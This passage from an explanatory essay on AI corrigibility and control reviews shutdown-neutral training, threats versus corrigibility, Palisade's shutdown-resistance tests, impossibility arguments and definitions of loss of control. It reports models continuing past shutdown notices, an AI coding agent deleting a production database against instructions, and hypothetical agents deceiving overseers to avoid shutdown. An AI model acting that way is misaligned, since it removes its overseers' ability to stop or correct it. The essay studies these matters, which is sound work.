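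The agent he has in mind has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers to do as well as possible in a run of either length, but doesn't prefer one length to the other. Suppose blocking the button would cost the purchasing agent €50. The agent would end up €50 worse off whether the run was short or long. If it judges a plan by how well the plan does at each length, it has no reason to block the button.

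*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents this way. The agents move around a grid collecting coins, and can step on a button to make the game longer. The training rewards them for being unpredictable about the game's length. Unpredictability is measured as −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l), where p(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The agents learned to score almost as high as possible on this measure, and to collect nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had.

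Thorstad objects that neutrality imposes a high "safety tax". Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers ten. An ordinary agent always makes the game longer and gets ten coins, while a neutral agent does so half the time and averages 5.5. The loss has no upper limit, because the long game could offer any number of coins. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail, and ignores that dodging the tax makes jail more likely.

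The training is meant to make an agent ignore how its actions affect the length of its run, though, because an agent that considered this would have a reason to resist shutdown. Whether the resulting loss of usefulness is acceptable depends on how often useful work requires an agent to keep itself running. Most of the purchasing agent's work doesn't, since the manager decides how long it runs.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences. It attaches a yes-or-no shutdown variable to every act and requires that the agent's preferences about ordinary outcomes and its preferences about shutdown not depend on each other.

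### Whether resistance is the default

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems show that shutdown is a serious obstacle. When he tells his dog to drop something disgusting, the dog drops it. The dog would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it if asked. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working but prefer to stop when told to. It may care about following people's wishes, and it may take an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing would be disastrous.

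Thornley thinks it could be hard to make agents do what people want in every case. Thorstad replies that not always doing what people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of how much the theorems prove. But an agent with the kind of bug Carey describes might not treat a shutdown request as a warning, so its response would depend entirely on whether it cared about following people's wishes.

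Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár, concerns what an agent learns to value in situations it never met in training. As Thorstad explains, they assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with good performance. If a goal favours shutdown in a new situation, we can swap the value it gives to shutdown with the value it gives to a state the agent can keep returning to. The result is an equally likely goal under which a patient agent avoids shutdown. If there are nine such states, at least nine goals favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours shutdown.

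Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because modern models generalise. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. This seems right about ordinary generalisation, but it doesn't establish how much a given model has learned about accepting shutdown, which may have come up rarely in its training.

### Other proposals

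Researcher Max Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI system's only goal, so that it has no other goal to protect from correction. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) sets out ways to train for this. For instance, developers could reward a model using Harms's formal measure of corrigibility, or have testers try to provoke incorrigible behaviour and then train the model against what they find.

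Corrigibility rules out manipulation, but nobody has a precise definition of manipulation. Harms doesn't know how to separate it formally from good advice. As a stopgap, he penalises the system for any change in people's values, compared with what those values would have been if the system had done nothing. The post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* objects that even plain facts can change what people want. Suppose the manager wants the cheapest napkins until her agent tells her that children make them. A system that avoided changing her mind would keep this from her. The post's author later allowed that this criticism might be overstated, but also suspects that no precise definition exists. People think of manipulation as interfering with someone's free will, but every decision has earlier causes, so a system that understood people well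 enough might find no clear line between manipulation and other influence.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi ranks an agent's goals, keeping the safety goals separate from the task reward and giving them enough weight to dominate it. If the agent can gain at most 10 points from its task and loses 100 by disabling its off switch, no success at the task makes disabling the switch worthwhile. Nayebi proves that a small set of such goals guarantees corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game where each side has private information.

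The guarantee depends on the safety goals being correct. Someone has to specify which states count as "off", and an agent with a sign error in its most heavily weighted goal would be worse than one with no safety goals. Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent is still safe after someone has tampered with it.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, aims to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one without making the agent perform worse. The agent scores each action by the reward it would expect if it could also block all future changes to its goal without losing any reward. It then picks the action with the best score, without looking further ahead. Every score already assumes that changes are blocked, so the agent gains nothing by actually blocking one. Hudson reports that this produced corrigible behaviour in grid games, and in language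 models whose prompts described such goals. The method relies on the agent's short-sightedness, because an agent that also cared about its future scores could have a reason to protect them.

### Corrigible systems and the definitions of control

Control is a relation between a controller and a system, while corrigibility is mainly a property of the system. If nobody ever checks a corrigible purchasing agent, nobody controls it, because no one is there to shut it down. Being able to stop an agent doesn't make it corrigible either, since revoking its login is force in Bachrach and Baratz's sense and works without the agent's compliance.

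On the power definition, a corrigible agent gives its controller nearly complete power over whether it shuts down. If it always shuts down when told to and never does so otherwise, Dahl's M for the shutdown order is 1. But this isn't evidence of power in Weber's sense, because the agent never resists.

The capability definition requires more than corrigibility. A manager who can always stop and retrain her agent can bring it into two important states, but may be unable to make it choose a particular supplier. In Soares and colleagues' account, the agent follows its normal goal between corrections. Still, a person who can reliably correct a system can keep trying until it does what she wants, so corrigibility can gradually give her control she doesn't yet have. The engineering definition also requires something like corrigibility, since feedback works only while the controller's corrections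 reach the system.

### The conflict between threats and corrigibility

The threat definition is harder to reconcile with corrigibility. In the compliance condition, c < L(p₁ − p₀), L is how much the system would lose from the penalty. If the penalty is shutdown and the system doesn't mind shutdown, L is 0 and the threat has no effect. If the system does mind shutdown, it has a reason to obey but also a reason to disable the off switch.

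In the earlier example, the system loses 30 if it complies and 100 if it is shut down, and the chance of shutdown is 0.1 if it complies and 0.5 if it defies the controller. It expects to lose 40 by complying and 50 by defying, so it complies. If it could also disable the switch, at a loss of k, and then defy the controller safely, it would do so whenever k was below 40.

Complying accounts for 30 of that 40, and the risk of being shut down despite complying accounts for the other 10. If the controller never shut down an obedient system, the system would gain only 30 by disabling the switch, however large a loss it assigned to shutdown. A controller who rarely shuts down obedient systems therefore gives them less reason to tamper with the switch.

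But the manager may also need to shut down a system that has done everything she asked, because the company that built it has found a flaw or has a better model. Suppose she always shuts down a disobedient system and has to shut down an obedient one half the time. The system expects to lose 100 by defying and 30 + 0.5 × 100 = 80 by complying. The threat still works, but the system would now accept a loss of up to 80 to disable the off switch. It is therefore more dangerous for systems to mind being shut down when people often need to shut down ones that have behaved well.

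The strict version of corrigibility logically conflicts with control by threat of shutdown. Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. But a controller who threatens an agent with shutdown needs it to have that incentive, so that it obeys her to avoid being shut down. The threat therefore doesn't work on any agent that meets their condition. It also doesn't work on Thornley's agents, which have no preference between a short run and a long one. Threats of retraining fail for the same reason if the agent is supposed to accept retraining as well.

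A weaker kind of corrigibility would still let the manager threaten the agent with shutdown. An agent like Thorstad's dog might prefer to stay on and yet accept shutdown when ordered, just as a man who dreads prison can go quietly when the police arrest him because he thinks it would be wrong to fight them. But the agent would have a reason to keep the manager from giving the order, for instance by making her Friday list look better than it was. To stay honest, it would have to dislike deceiving her more than it disliked shutdown.

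The agent in the off-switch game may not need a threat to comply. If the manager says she will shut it down unless it buys cheaper napkins, it learns that she wants cheaper napkins and buys them for that reason. An observer might think the threat worked, but a request would have had the same effect.

The controller can also threaten a penalty other than shutdown. The manager could threaten to cut the agent's monthly cap from €30,000 to €20,000. An agent that wants full shelves would mind this even if it were indifferent to shutdown. It would also have a reason to resist the cut, but losing control of the cap would be less dangerous as long as the manager could still turn the agent off in an emergency.

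Suppose the agent scores 10 for a normal month, 6 for a month with the lower cap, and always 10 for shutting down when told. Once she cuts the cap, shutting down scores higher than continuing to run, so the agent has an incentive to misbehave until she turns it off. To prevent this, the score for shutting down must also drop to 6 when she cuts the cap.

Utility indifference in its 2015 form makes such adjustments, but it would probably defeat this threat in another way. The agent could overspend and arrange for someone to press its button whenever the manager cut its cap. The agent counts only cases in which nobody presses the button, so it would ignore any case in which she cut the cap. It would manage the bad news of a lower cap as it manages tails in the coin example. Causal indifference avoids this because the agent ignores its own influence on the button. Thornley's proposal should avoid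 it too, because a month with the lower cap is worse than a month of the same length with the higher one.

Threatening shutdown therefore does create the conflict, but a controller can avoid it by threatening only other penalties. This requires an agent that cares about its work but not about how long it runs, and penalties that affect only the work. Researchers have trained something like this indifference to running time into agents in small gridworlds, but those agents are much simpler than a deployed language model.

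### Shutdown tests on language models

In 2025, the research group Palisade Research tested whether language models accept shutdown. According to Thorstad, the researchers gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would cause it to shut down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

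In those runs, the models had instructions to finish the problems but none to accept shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but only 2 percent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

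By Dahl's subtraction, the first of these instructions lowered the rate of resistance by at least 86 percentage points for o3 and GPT-5, but by no more than 23 points for Grok 4.

A Google DeepMind team then ran the same kind of test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, examined the model's written reasoning, and concluded in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown came first. Thorstad reports that the team also got this result with three leading models by explaining how to comply, and separately by telling them that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. This last result is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, which should have made the prospect of replacement alarming.

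The reply is good evidence against a survival instinct, but it doesn't remove the concern behind corrigibility. In Russell's coffee argument, a machine with a task treats shutdown as an obstacle even if it doesn't value its own existence, which is roughly what Google DeepMind found. Clear instructions solve the problem when their writer has thought about shutdown and ranked it above the task, but people also need an off switch when the instructions are badly written. Grok 4 resisted shutdown in most runs even after a plain instruction to comply.

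In June 2026, Thorstad still considered Palisade's study the most comprehensive of its kind, but he warned against concluding much from it, because it used one harmless task and most of the thirteen models showed little sign of resisting. It also can't show whether newer models would behave the same way.

Neither group tested whether threats of shutdown increase resistance. The earlier idea for testing threats with a spending limit could be adapted to find out, by making shutdown the penalty and counting how often the model interfered with shutdown. If the threat increased both obedience and interference, threats and corrigibility would conflict in practice as well as in theory.

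## Arguments that advanced AI cannot be controlled

Several writers argue that people could not control an AI system far more capable than themselves, and that better engineering wouldn't help because the obstacle is logical or mathematical. Shutdown tests on present models can't show whether such control is possible.

These arguments differ in how much control they are meant to rule out, and for how long. A wholesaler's purchasing manager would have total control of her AI agent if she could make it do anything it is able to do, in any circumstances. She would have enough control for a particular purpose if, for example, it couldn't spend more than €30,000 a month. Either kind of control could last for an afternoon or for as long as the agent exists. A proof that total control of an AI system is impossible wouldn't show that the spending cap will fail. Even a proof that every cap eventually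 fails wouldn't show when this one will.

### Does limiting something take at least as much intelligence?

Rudnick argues that people can't control a superintelligence in any possible world, just as no possible world contains a married bachelor. He uses "control" to mean limiting what the system can do. The capability definition is stricter, because the controller must also be able to choose which state the system ends up in. If people couldn't limit a superintelligence, they couldn't control it in that sense either.

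His argument has three main premises:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who solves the control problem has a way of limiting what the superintelligence can do.
3. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.

If people solved the control problem, some human would be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the first premise. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends on the third premise, which together with the first immediately implies that no human can limit a superintelligence. The definition of superintelligence can't support the third premise, because it covers only how well a system thinks, not who can restrain it.

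Rudnick uses a parasitic fungus, *Ophiocordyceps*, to test the premise that a less intelligent being cannot control a more intelligent one. The fungus is less intelligent than the ants it infects, but it controls them. An infected ant bites down on a leaf high in a tree, and the fungus later grows out of the ant's body and infects more ants. Researchers found the fungus in the ants' muscles but not in their brains, so it appears to move the ant directly, without changing what the ant wants.

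Rudnick accepts this and concludes that intelligence isn't generally necessary for limiting things. He therefore restricts the premise to superintelligences. He suggests that above some threshold of intelligence, only an equal may be able to impose limits, but he admits that he doesn't know why such a threshold would exist. The restriction removes the ant as a counterexample, but it also weakens the claim that the conclusion is a matter of logic, because the existence of a threshold would have to be established with evidence.

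Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, twice played an AI locked in a box that could communicate only by text. In each game, the other player stood to get $10 for keeping him in. Both let him out, and Yudkowsky has never explained how he persuaded them. These games suggest that a gatekeeper who can open the box is a weak point, but they are weak evidence about a box that nobody can open from outside.

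Rudnick also compares control to chess. Nobody can beat the chess program AlphaZero in a fair game without being as good at chess as it is. In the game of controlling a superintelligence, he says, the only rules are the laws of physics, so the more intelligent side wins. But the laws of physics don't require the two sides to start out equal. A chess program with only a king can't win, however well it plays, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Developers choose the starting position when they decide what hardware a system runs on and what it connects to. They might give up that advantage, or the system might find a move that nobody thought of, but neither is logically necessary.

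One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every possible world. Suppose a superintelligence runs on a computer with no connections, and a timer destroys the computer after one second. In at least some worlds like this, the system can't affect anything outside the computer in that second, so whoever set the timer has limited the system.

Rudnick considers two other objections. The first is that developers might give an AI a goal while it is only as intelligent as a person, and it might keep that goal as it improves itself, just as Gandhi would refuse to press a button that made him want to kill people. The second is that a superintelligence might agree to a limit. Rudnick replies that neither would be "significant" control, which requires a limit that exists only because someone imposed it and that lasts as long as the system does. The goal could change, for example if a cosmic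 ray altered the system's memory, and the system could withdraw its consent to the limit.

Rudnick's point about consent is reasonable, because people may be unable to do anything if the system changes its mind. But his demand for permanence rules out too much. A cosmic ray could also damage a limit imposed by a controller more intelligent than the system, so greater intelligence wouldn't guarantee significant control. By the same standard, nobody controls a car whose brakes might fail during its lifetime. The timer also meets both of his conditions, because someone had to set it and it lasts exactly as long as the system.

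### Telling a car to stop

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, but accepts that people can fully control a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. He distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

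| Type | What the car does | What the passenger still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | When and where it stops |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder | That it stops soon |
| Aligned | Infers that she probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop | The purpose, if the car has inferred it correctly |
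| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and takes her to the gym because exercise would do her good | Nothing |

From each row to the next, the car relies more on its own judgement and less on the passenger's. Yampolskiy thinks this forces a choice between safety and control. Under explicit control, people suffer from their own mistakes and from other people's malice. Under delegated control, they are at the mercy of the machine. The two types in between give up some safety for some control without guaranteeing either. "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both", he writes. He expects people to have less control as systems become more capable, and thinks the best they can hope for is to give up some capability to keep some control.

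Whether the passenger loses control as the car uses more judgement depends on what control means. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines A as controlling B if A can influence B to achieve A's "desired subset of state space". A state here is a condition of the whole universe, so the passenger's desired subset might be every state in which the car is stationary and she is unhurt. This is close to the capability definition, but it refers to the states A actually wants rather than whichever states A might want.

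On this definition, the passenger may have more control over the car that pulls onto the hard shoulder than over the one that stops dead, because she wanted to stop but didn't want a lorry to hit her. Brcic and Yampolskiy define safety for A as staying within A's desired subset, so for any one person, control and safety concern the same set of states. The conflict between them must come from elsewhere, such as a difference between what the passenger says and what she wants, or a wish for something that will hurt her.

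Protection also does not always increase as authority decreases. Suppose that 95 of every 100 passengers who ask to stop need a toilet and the other 5 have smelled smoke. A car that always drives on to the next rest stop suits the 95 but endangers the 5, who would be safer in the car that pulls over at once. A better car would act on the most likely reason by default but treat "stop right now" as an order to stop at the first safe place.

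Some conflict between obeying people and protecting them would remain. If a drunk passenger insists that a self-driving car stop in the fast lane for a joke, the car cannot fully obey him and fully protect him, so its designer has to decide whether it obeys. Taxi drivers face the same choice, and most people would let the driver refuse. With a superintelligence, the passenger would be worse off, mainly because he might be unable to tell a wise refusal from a bad one.

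Yampolskiy's formal argument against explicit control rests on the paradox of ordering an AI to disobey. Whether the AI obeys or disobeys, it violates the order, so he concludes that explicit control can't be complete. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that this applies only to explicit control, under "degenerate conditions", and that it would equally show that people can't control each other or themselves. Their definition also explains why the paradox matters so little in practice: the order to disobey doesn't specify a state for the AI to be in, so the person who gives it doesn't miss any outcome that more control would have brought. The paradox rules out total control in the sense of compliance with every sentence anyone can utter, but it doesn't prevent someone from stopping a car.

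Yampolskiy's argument about delegated control is stronger. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should carry out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy replies that such people might differ so much from us that the AI would be serving someone else. He is right that if an AI ignores what living people tell it, those people don't control it, however well it treats them.

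Yampolskiy also argues that malicious users pose a dilemma. If an AI is designed so that they can't control it, the rest of us lose control of it too, and if it isn't, they can use it to do harm. He treats humanity as a single controller, but a system can obey some people and not others. For example, a car that starts only for its owner keeps thieves out without reducing the owner's control, though this doesn't help if the owner is malicious.

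He quotes a related proof that nobody can control all AI systems at once. In it, someone takes a program with proven safety features, removes those features, and spreads copies too widely for anyone to recall them, which leaves an unsafe version available to everybody. The proof is about controlling every AI system in existence, so it wouldn't reduce the manager's control over the one agent she uses.

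### A test for every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, rely on a theorem from computer science. They model a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the result. They call the machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. Control in this sense requires a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always correctly determines whether running R on D would hurt anyone.

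Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can say, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect Harm procedure would solve it:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
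3. The new program does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Asking Harm about the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.

No procedure can determine, for every program T and input I, whether T halts on I, so no Harm procedure can be perfect. To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could simulate any program and take at least one harmful action.

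The proof is correct, but it shows only that no single procedure can be right about every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that engineers need to understand particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras' theorem.

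The assumption that a superintelligence could simulate any program is meant to close this gap. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that human-level or better performance wouldn't require running them. A person with a pencil and enough paper could in principle carry out any computation, but people choose which ones to carry out, usually for a reason.

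The gate also has to let every harmless program through. Without that requirement, a safe gate is easy to build, since even a checker that blocks everything would never let any harm through. A less extreme checker could answer "harmless", "harmful" or "don't know", and block everything it hadn't shown to be harmless. It would block the program in the proof after finding the harmful step at the end, without working out whether T ever stops. If T would have run forever, blocking the program would be unnecessary. The theorem doesn't establish how much useful work a cautious checker would block, which is what matters in practice.

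A time limit also changes the problem. No general method can determine whether any given program will ever stop, but anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it in isolation for that many steps. This is a weak remedy for a system that acts on people, but only for practical reasons. The test may take as long as the job itself, and a tester can't reproduce the whole world in a laboratory.

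Some controls work without predicting what the program will do. The wholesaler's ordering system adds up prices and rejects any order that would break the monthly cap, whatever computation produced the order. This works because prices are easy to check. Checking whether an email will mislead a supplier is much harder, and a superintelligence could presumably do a great deal of harm with emails.

Alfonseca and colleagues recognise several of these limits. They allow for approximate solutions with a small rate of error, and they mention that engineers already verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt such restrictions could suit a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change. They also compare the task to finding "busy beavers", very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general procedure can identify them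 all. A procedure exists for machines of any given size, but it has to become more complex without limit as the machines grow. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, people knew the answer for certain only for machines with up to four internal states.

This comparison is more worrying than the theorem because it concerns how hard particular cases can be. CSER agrees that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and considers this a serious source of risk. Its examples of successful verification come mainly from software whose rules people wrote. A language model has no such rules, so it is much harder to verify.

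Yampolskiy uses similar mathematics and considers the objection that people can design an AI to be safe, so they needn't deal with an arbitrary one. He quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote that people would have roughly no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine from outer space, but that fortunately they don't face that task. Yampolskiy accepts the objection in theory but doubts that it will hold in practice. He estimates the odds from attendance at a major machine-learning conference, which drew about 10,000 people, at most 100 of whom attended a safety workshop there. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, their chance of building the first general AI would be only 1,000/(1,000 + 9,900), or about 9 percent. He therefore puts the chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI at about 91 percent.

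The estimate is a guess about who will do the work, so it can't make the conclusion mathematical. It also assumes that a developer who isn't a safety researcher will produce an arbitrary program, but such a developer trains the system for a purpose, tests it, and can limit what it connects to. Yampolskiy's underlying worry is still sensible, because being able to design a controllable system doesn't help if the people who build the first advanced system don't use that ability.

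Nayebi's 2025 paper on corrigible agents contains a guarantee for one design in one game and an impossibility result. The two are compatible because the impossibility result concerns a method that would have to work for every agent.

News coverage made the 2021 theorem sound broader than it is. The press release was titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* (Max Planck Society). In an interview with Yuan (2021), Alfonseca extended the conclusion to AI as intelligent as people, and asked whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. Presumably it isn't, but an employer can stop a clerk from emptying the firm's account by requiring a second signature, even if the employer can't predict everything the clerk will do.

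### Too few responses

Another argument starts from Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which the number of possible outcomes can't fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. If a superintelligence can make 1,000 different moves and people have 10 ways to respond, at least 100 outcomes remain possible, so people can't guarantee the one they want. The argument uses the engineering definition, in which control means cancelling disturbances to keep a quantity near a target.

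Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Conant and Ashby, which he takes to mean that every effective regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. He argues that people can't model a mind much more capable than their own, and so can't regulate it. Brcic and Yampolskiy interpret the theorem more narrowly, as describing only the simplest of the *optimal* regulators. A regulator can be good enough without being optimal. The heater that responded only to the room's temperature had no model of the walls or the weather, but still kept the room within a few degrees of its target.

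People also don't have to match every move. If they restrict the system to 50 moves, their 10 responses could reduce the outcomes to 5, and if they restrict it to 10 moves, they may be able to reduce the outcomes to one. They may not need to go that far, because all 100 of the original outcomes might be acceptable.

A veto is even more powerful, because it doesn't fit the assumption in Ashby's proof that one response never gives the same outcome against two different disturbances. Suppose an AI system searches through a billion molecules and can only propose one at a time to a committee, which decides whether a laboratory makes it. The committee can block any of the billion possible proposals with the same response, because whenever it says no, the laboratory makes nothing.

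Yampolskiy anticipates part of this when he argues that a superintelligence must be able to create new knowledge to cope with the real world, and that nobody can limit its output without removing the variety that makes it useful. His argument holds for a system that has to act quickly and in many places at once, such as one defending a computer network. It applies less to the drug-design system, whose variety is mostly in the designs it searches through, not in the actions it can take.

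The committee still has to approve some actions, or the system is useless, and it needs information to choose them well. Yampolskiy quotes a result by Touchette and Lloyd that limits how much information can help. Each bit a controller gathers can reduce a system's disorder by at most one bit more than she could have managed without it. If the remaining outcomes are equally likely, the answer to one yes-or-no question lets her halve their number at most. A committee that can't distinguish a medicine from a slow poison gets little benefit from its veto until it runs tests. Regulators approve drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials show enough about their effects. But a superintelligence that wanted to deceive the regulators could look for a poison that passes the trials.

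People can also use machines to add responses, as they do with spam filters, but the machines then need controlling too. Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that an AI that switches on a more powerful AI faces the same control problem that people do. Alfonseca and colleagues think that one AI can't guarantee that another will never cause a catastrophe. These arguments are a good reason not to rely on a second superintelligence to watch the first, but they have less force against simple devices like the spending cap, which people can check completely.

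### Control that never lapses

How long control must last matters as much as the number of responses. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a question about how people could keep "sufficient control, indefinitely" over entities more intelligent than they are. People may be able to keep sufficient control for a decade even if they can't keep it forever.

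If a safeguard has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance that it is still working after 10 years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. After 100 years the chance is 37 percent, and after 500 years it is less than 1 percent. With any fixed chance of failure, however small, the safeguard will almost certainly fail at some point.

Permanent control isn't impossible just because some risk of failure always remains, since that risk could shrink over time. If the chance of failure starts at 1 percent a year and people halve it every year, the yearly chances add up to only 2 percent, and the safeguard has about a 98 percent chance of never failing. Improving a safeguard that fast forever would be extraordinary, especially if the system were also improving. But an argument that permanent control is impossible has to show that people couldn't reduce the risk quickly enough.

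It also matters whether people can recover from a failure. Brcic and Yampolskiy call an outcome catastrophic if it leaves no way back to the states someone wants. If the purchasing manager loses her password for a day, she loses control of her agent but can regain it. Indefinite control in a looser sense requires only that people can recover from every lapse, which is a much weaker condition than having no lapses.

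A research programme described on the EA Forum page *Limits to Control* aims to prove that AI can't remain safe in the long term, which it defines as forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. It concerns "fully autonomous" AI, meaning artificial parts that keep learning from their environment and maintain themselves without people. To control its own effects, such a system would have to detect, model and correct them. The programme looks for effects that the system could not correct in this way and that would push conditions on Earth outside the range people need to survive.

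The programme would have to find effects that nobody can correct and also prove that they lead to dangerous outcomes, because uncorrected effects may fade on their own. In the earlier example of two rooms, the heater couldn't affect the conservatory, but the conservatory's temperature drifted back to normal anyway. A proof that the effects are dangerous would apply to AI that no longer needs people, so the simplest precaution would be to keep AI systems dependent on power and parts that people supply.

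## Judging an AI system by each definition

People have to judge whether they control the AI systems they run now, even if nobody can control advanced AI forever. Laws and safety reports usually approach this by defining loss of control, and their definitions make different assumptions about what people have lost.

### What counts as losing control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares several definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is close to the capability definition because it concerns what people can do, but it covers only three abilities. A 2025 bill by two United States senators lists things a system might do, such as disobeying its instructions or subverting its shutdown mechanism. This is closer to the power definition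 because it depends on whether the system obeys. If a model followed every instruction but nobody could shut it down, people would have lost control under the Code, but not under the bill until the model misbehaved.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apply a stricter test, counting control as lost only if AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". They don't define control itself, so this condition about recovery could be added to any of the four definitions. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues thought it unclear whether that included cases where regaining control was possible but extremely costly. The new wording does include them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts this wording for emergency planning,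 adds that a permanent loss of control wouldn't always mean extinction, since humanity might survive but become marginal.

The Code's and the Safety Report's definitions can give different results for the same event. Stix and colleagues mention an AI coding system that deleted a company's production database after people had told it not to change anything. They think this could count as a loss of control under the Code, because nobody could reliably direct the system. It wouldn't count under the Safety Report, because regaining control was simple.

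Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) use something like the engineering definition in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology. An operator loses control when a system departs so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. Departures are tolerable as long as the operator can still correct them. Aviation uses "loss of control" in a related way, for an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path.

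They also distinguish losing control *of* AI, when a system gets round its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when people gradually hand over their decisions. They compare this to the Soviet Union, where citizens gradually gave up control of property and free speech to the party while the political system developed in ways that nobody fully controlled. The comparison works better for losing control *to* something, which is a matter of power, because the Soviet state consisted of people who could have refused to obey. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both scenarios in which people passively give up control and scenarios in which AI systems undermine it.

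None of these definitions relies on threats. Nobody counts control as lost because a system has stopped minding penalties.

Stix and colleagues also proposed a scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and could estimate an economic cost for 12 of them. They converted each cost into a score,

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion),

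so that a loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. An event that costs less than about $1.4 billion, or 62 points, is only a "deviation". They took that threshold from a United States government assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, like human extinction.

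Stix and colleagues intended their scale to have two dimensions, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but they used the same cost estimate for both, so all 12 scenarios lie on one diagonal line. A system that nobody could stop would get a low persistence score if it did little damage. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy. A government could use the current scale to estimate how much damage to prepare for, but not how much control anyone has.

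### Four verdicts on one purchasing agent

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing manager spends a month testing a copy of her agent on pretend suppliers. She revokes its login 50 times, and each time it stops ordering within a minute. She tells it to keep ten days' stock of everything, and the stock stays between eight and twelve days' worth even when she delays deliveries.

She then tells the agent to let the paper cups run out because the firm is going to stop selling them, although its usual aim is to keep the shelves full. It reorders cups in every run without this instruction, but stops buying them in 70 runs out of 100 when given it. The rate stays the same when she adds a threat to suspend the agent for a month if it buys any cups, and other penalties make no difference. Finally, she picks one of the firm's ten suppliers at random and tells the agent to use it, which it does 54 times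 in 100.

| Definition | Question to ask | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Does a measured quantity stay near the value she chose when something disturbs it? | Stock stays within two days of the ten-day target despite late deliveries | Yes, for stock levels |
| Power | Does her instruction change what the agent does? | It stops buying cups in 70 runs of 100 with the instruction and in none without it, so M = 0.7 | Mostly |
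| Threat | Does a penalty make obeying its better option? | It obeys 70 times in 100 with or without the threat | No |
| Capability | Can she bring about whichever outcome she picks? | She can stop it in 50 attempts out of 50, but gets a randomly chosen supplier only 54 times in 100 | Yes for stopping it, no for choosing its supplier |

These verdicts are compatible because they concern different outcomes and different means. They are also less certain than they look. A login control that failed 6 percent of the time would still pass all 50 tests about once in 22 such series. With only 100 runs in each condition, the manager could easily miss a threat's effect on the rate of obedience, even if it were 10 percentage points. The agent might also ignore the threat of a month's suspension only because it plans no further ahead than the next delivery. If so, a version that planned further ahead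 could respond to the same threat.

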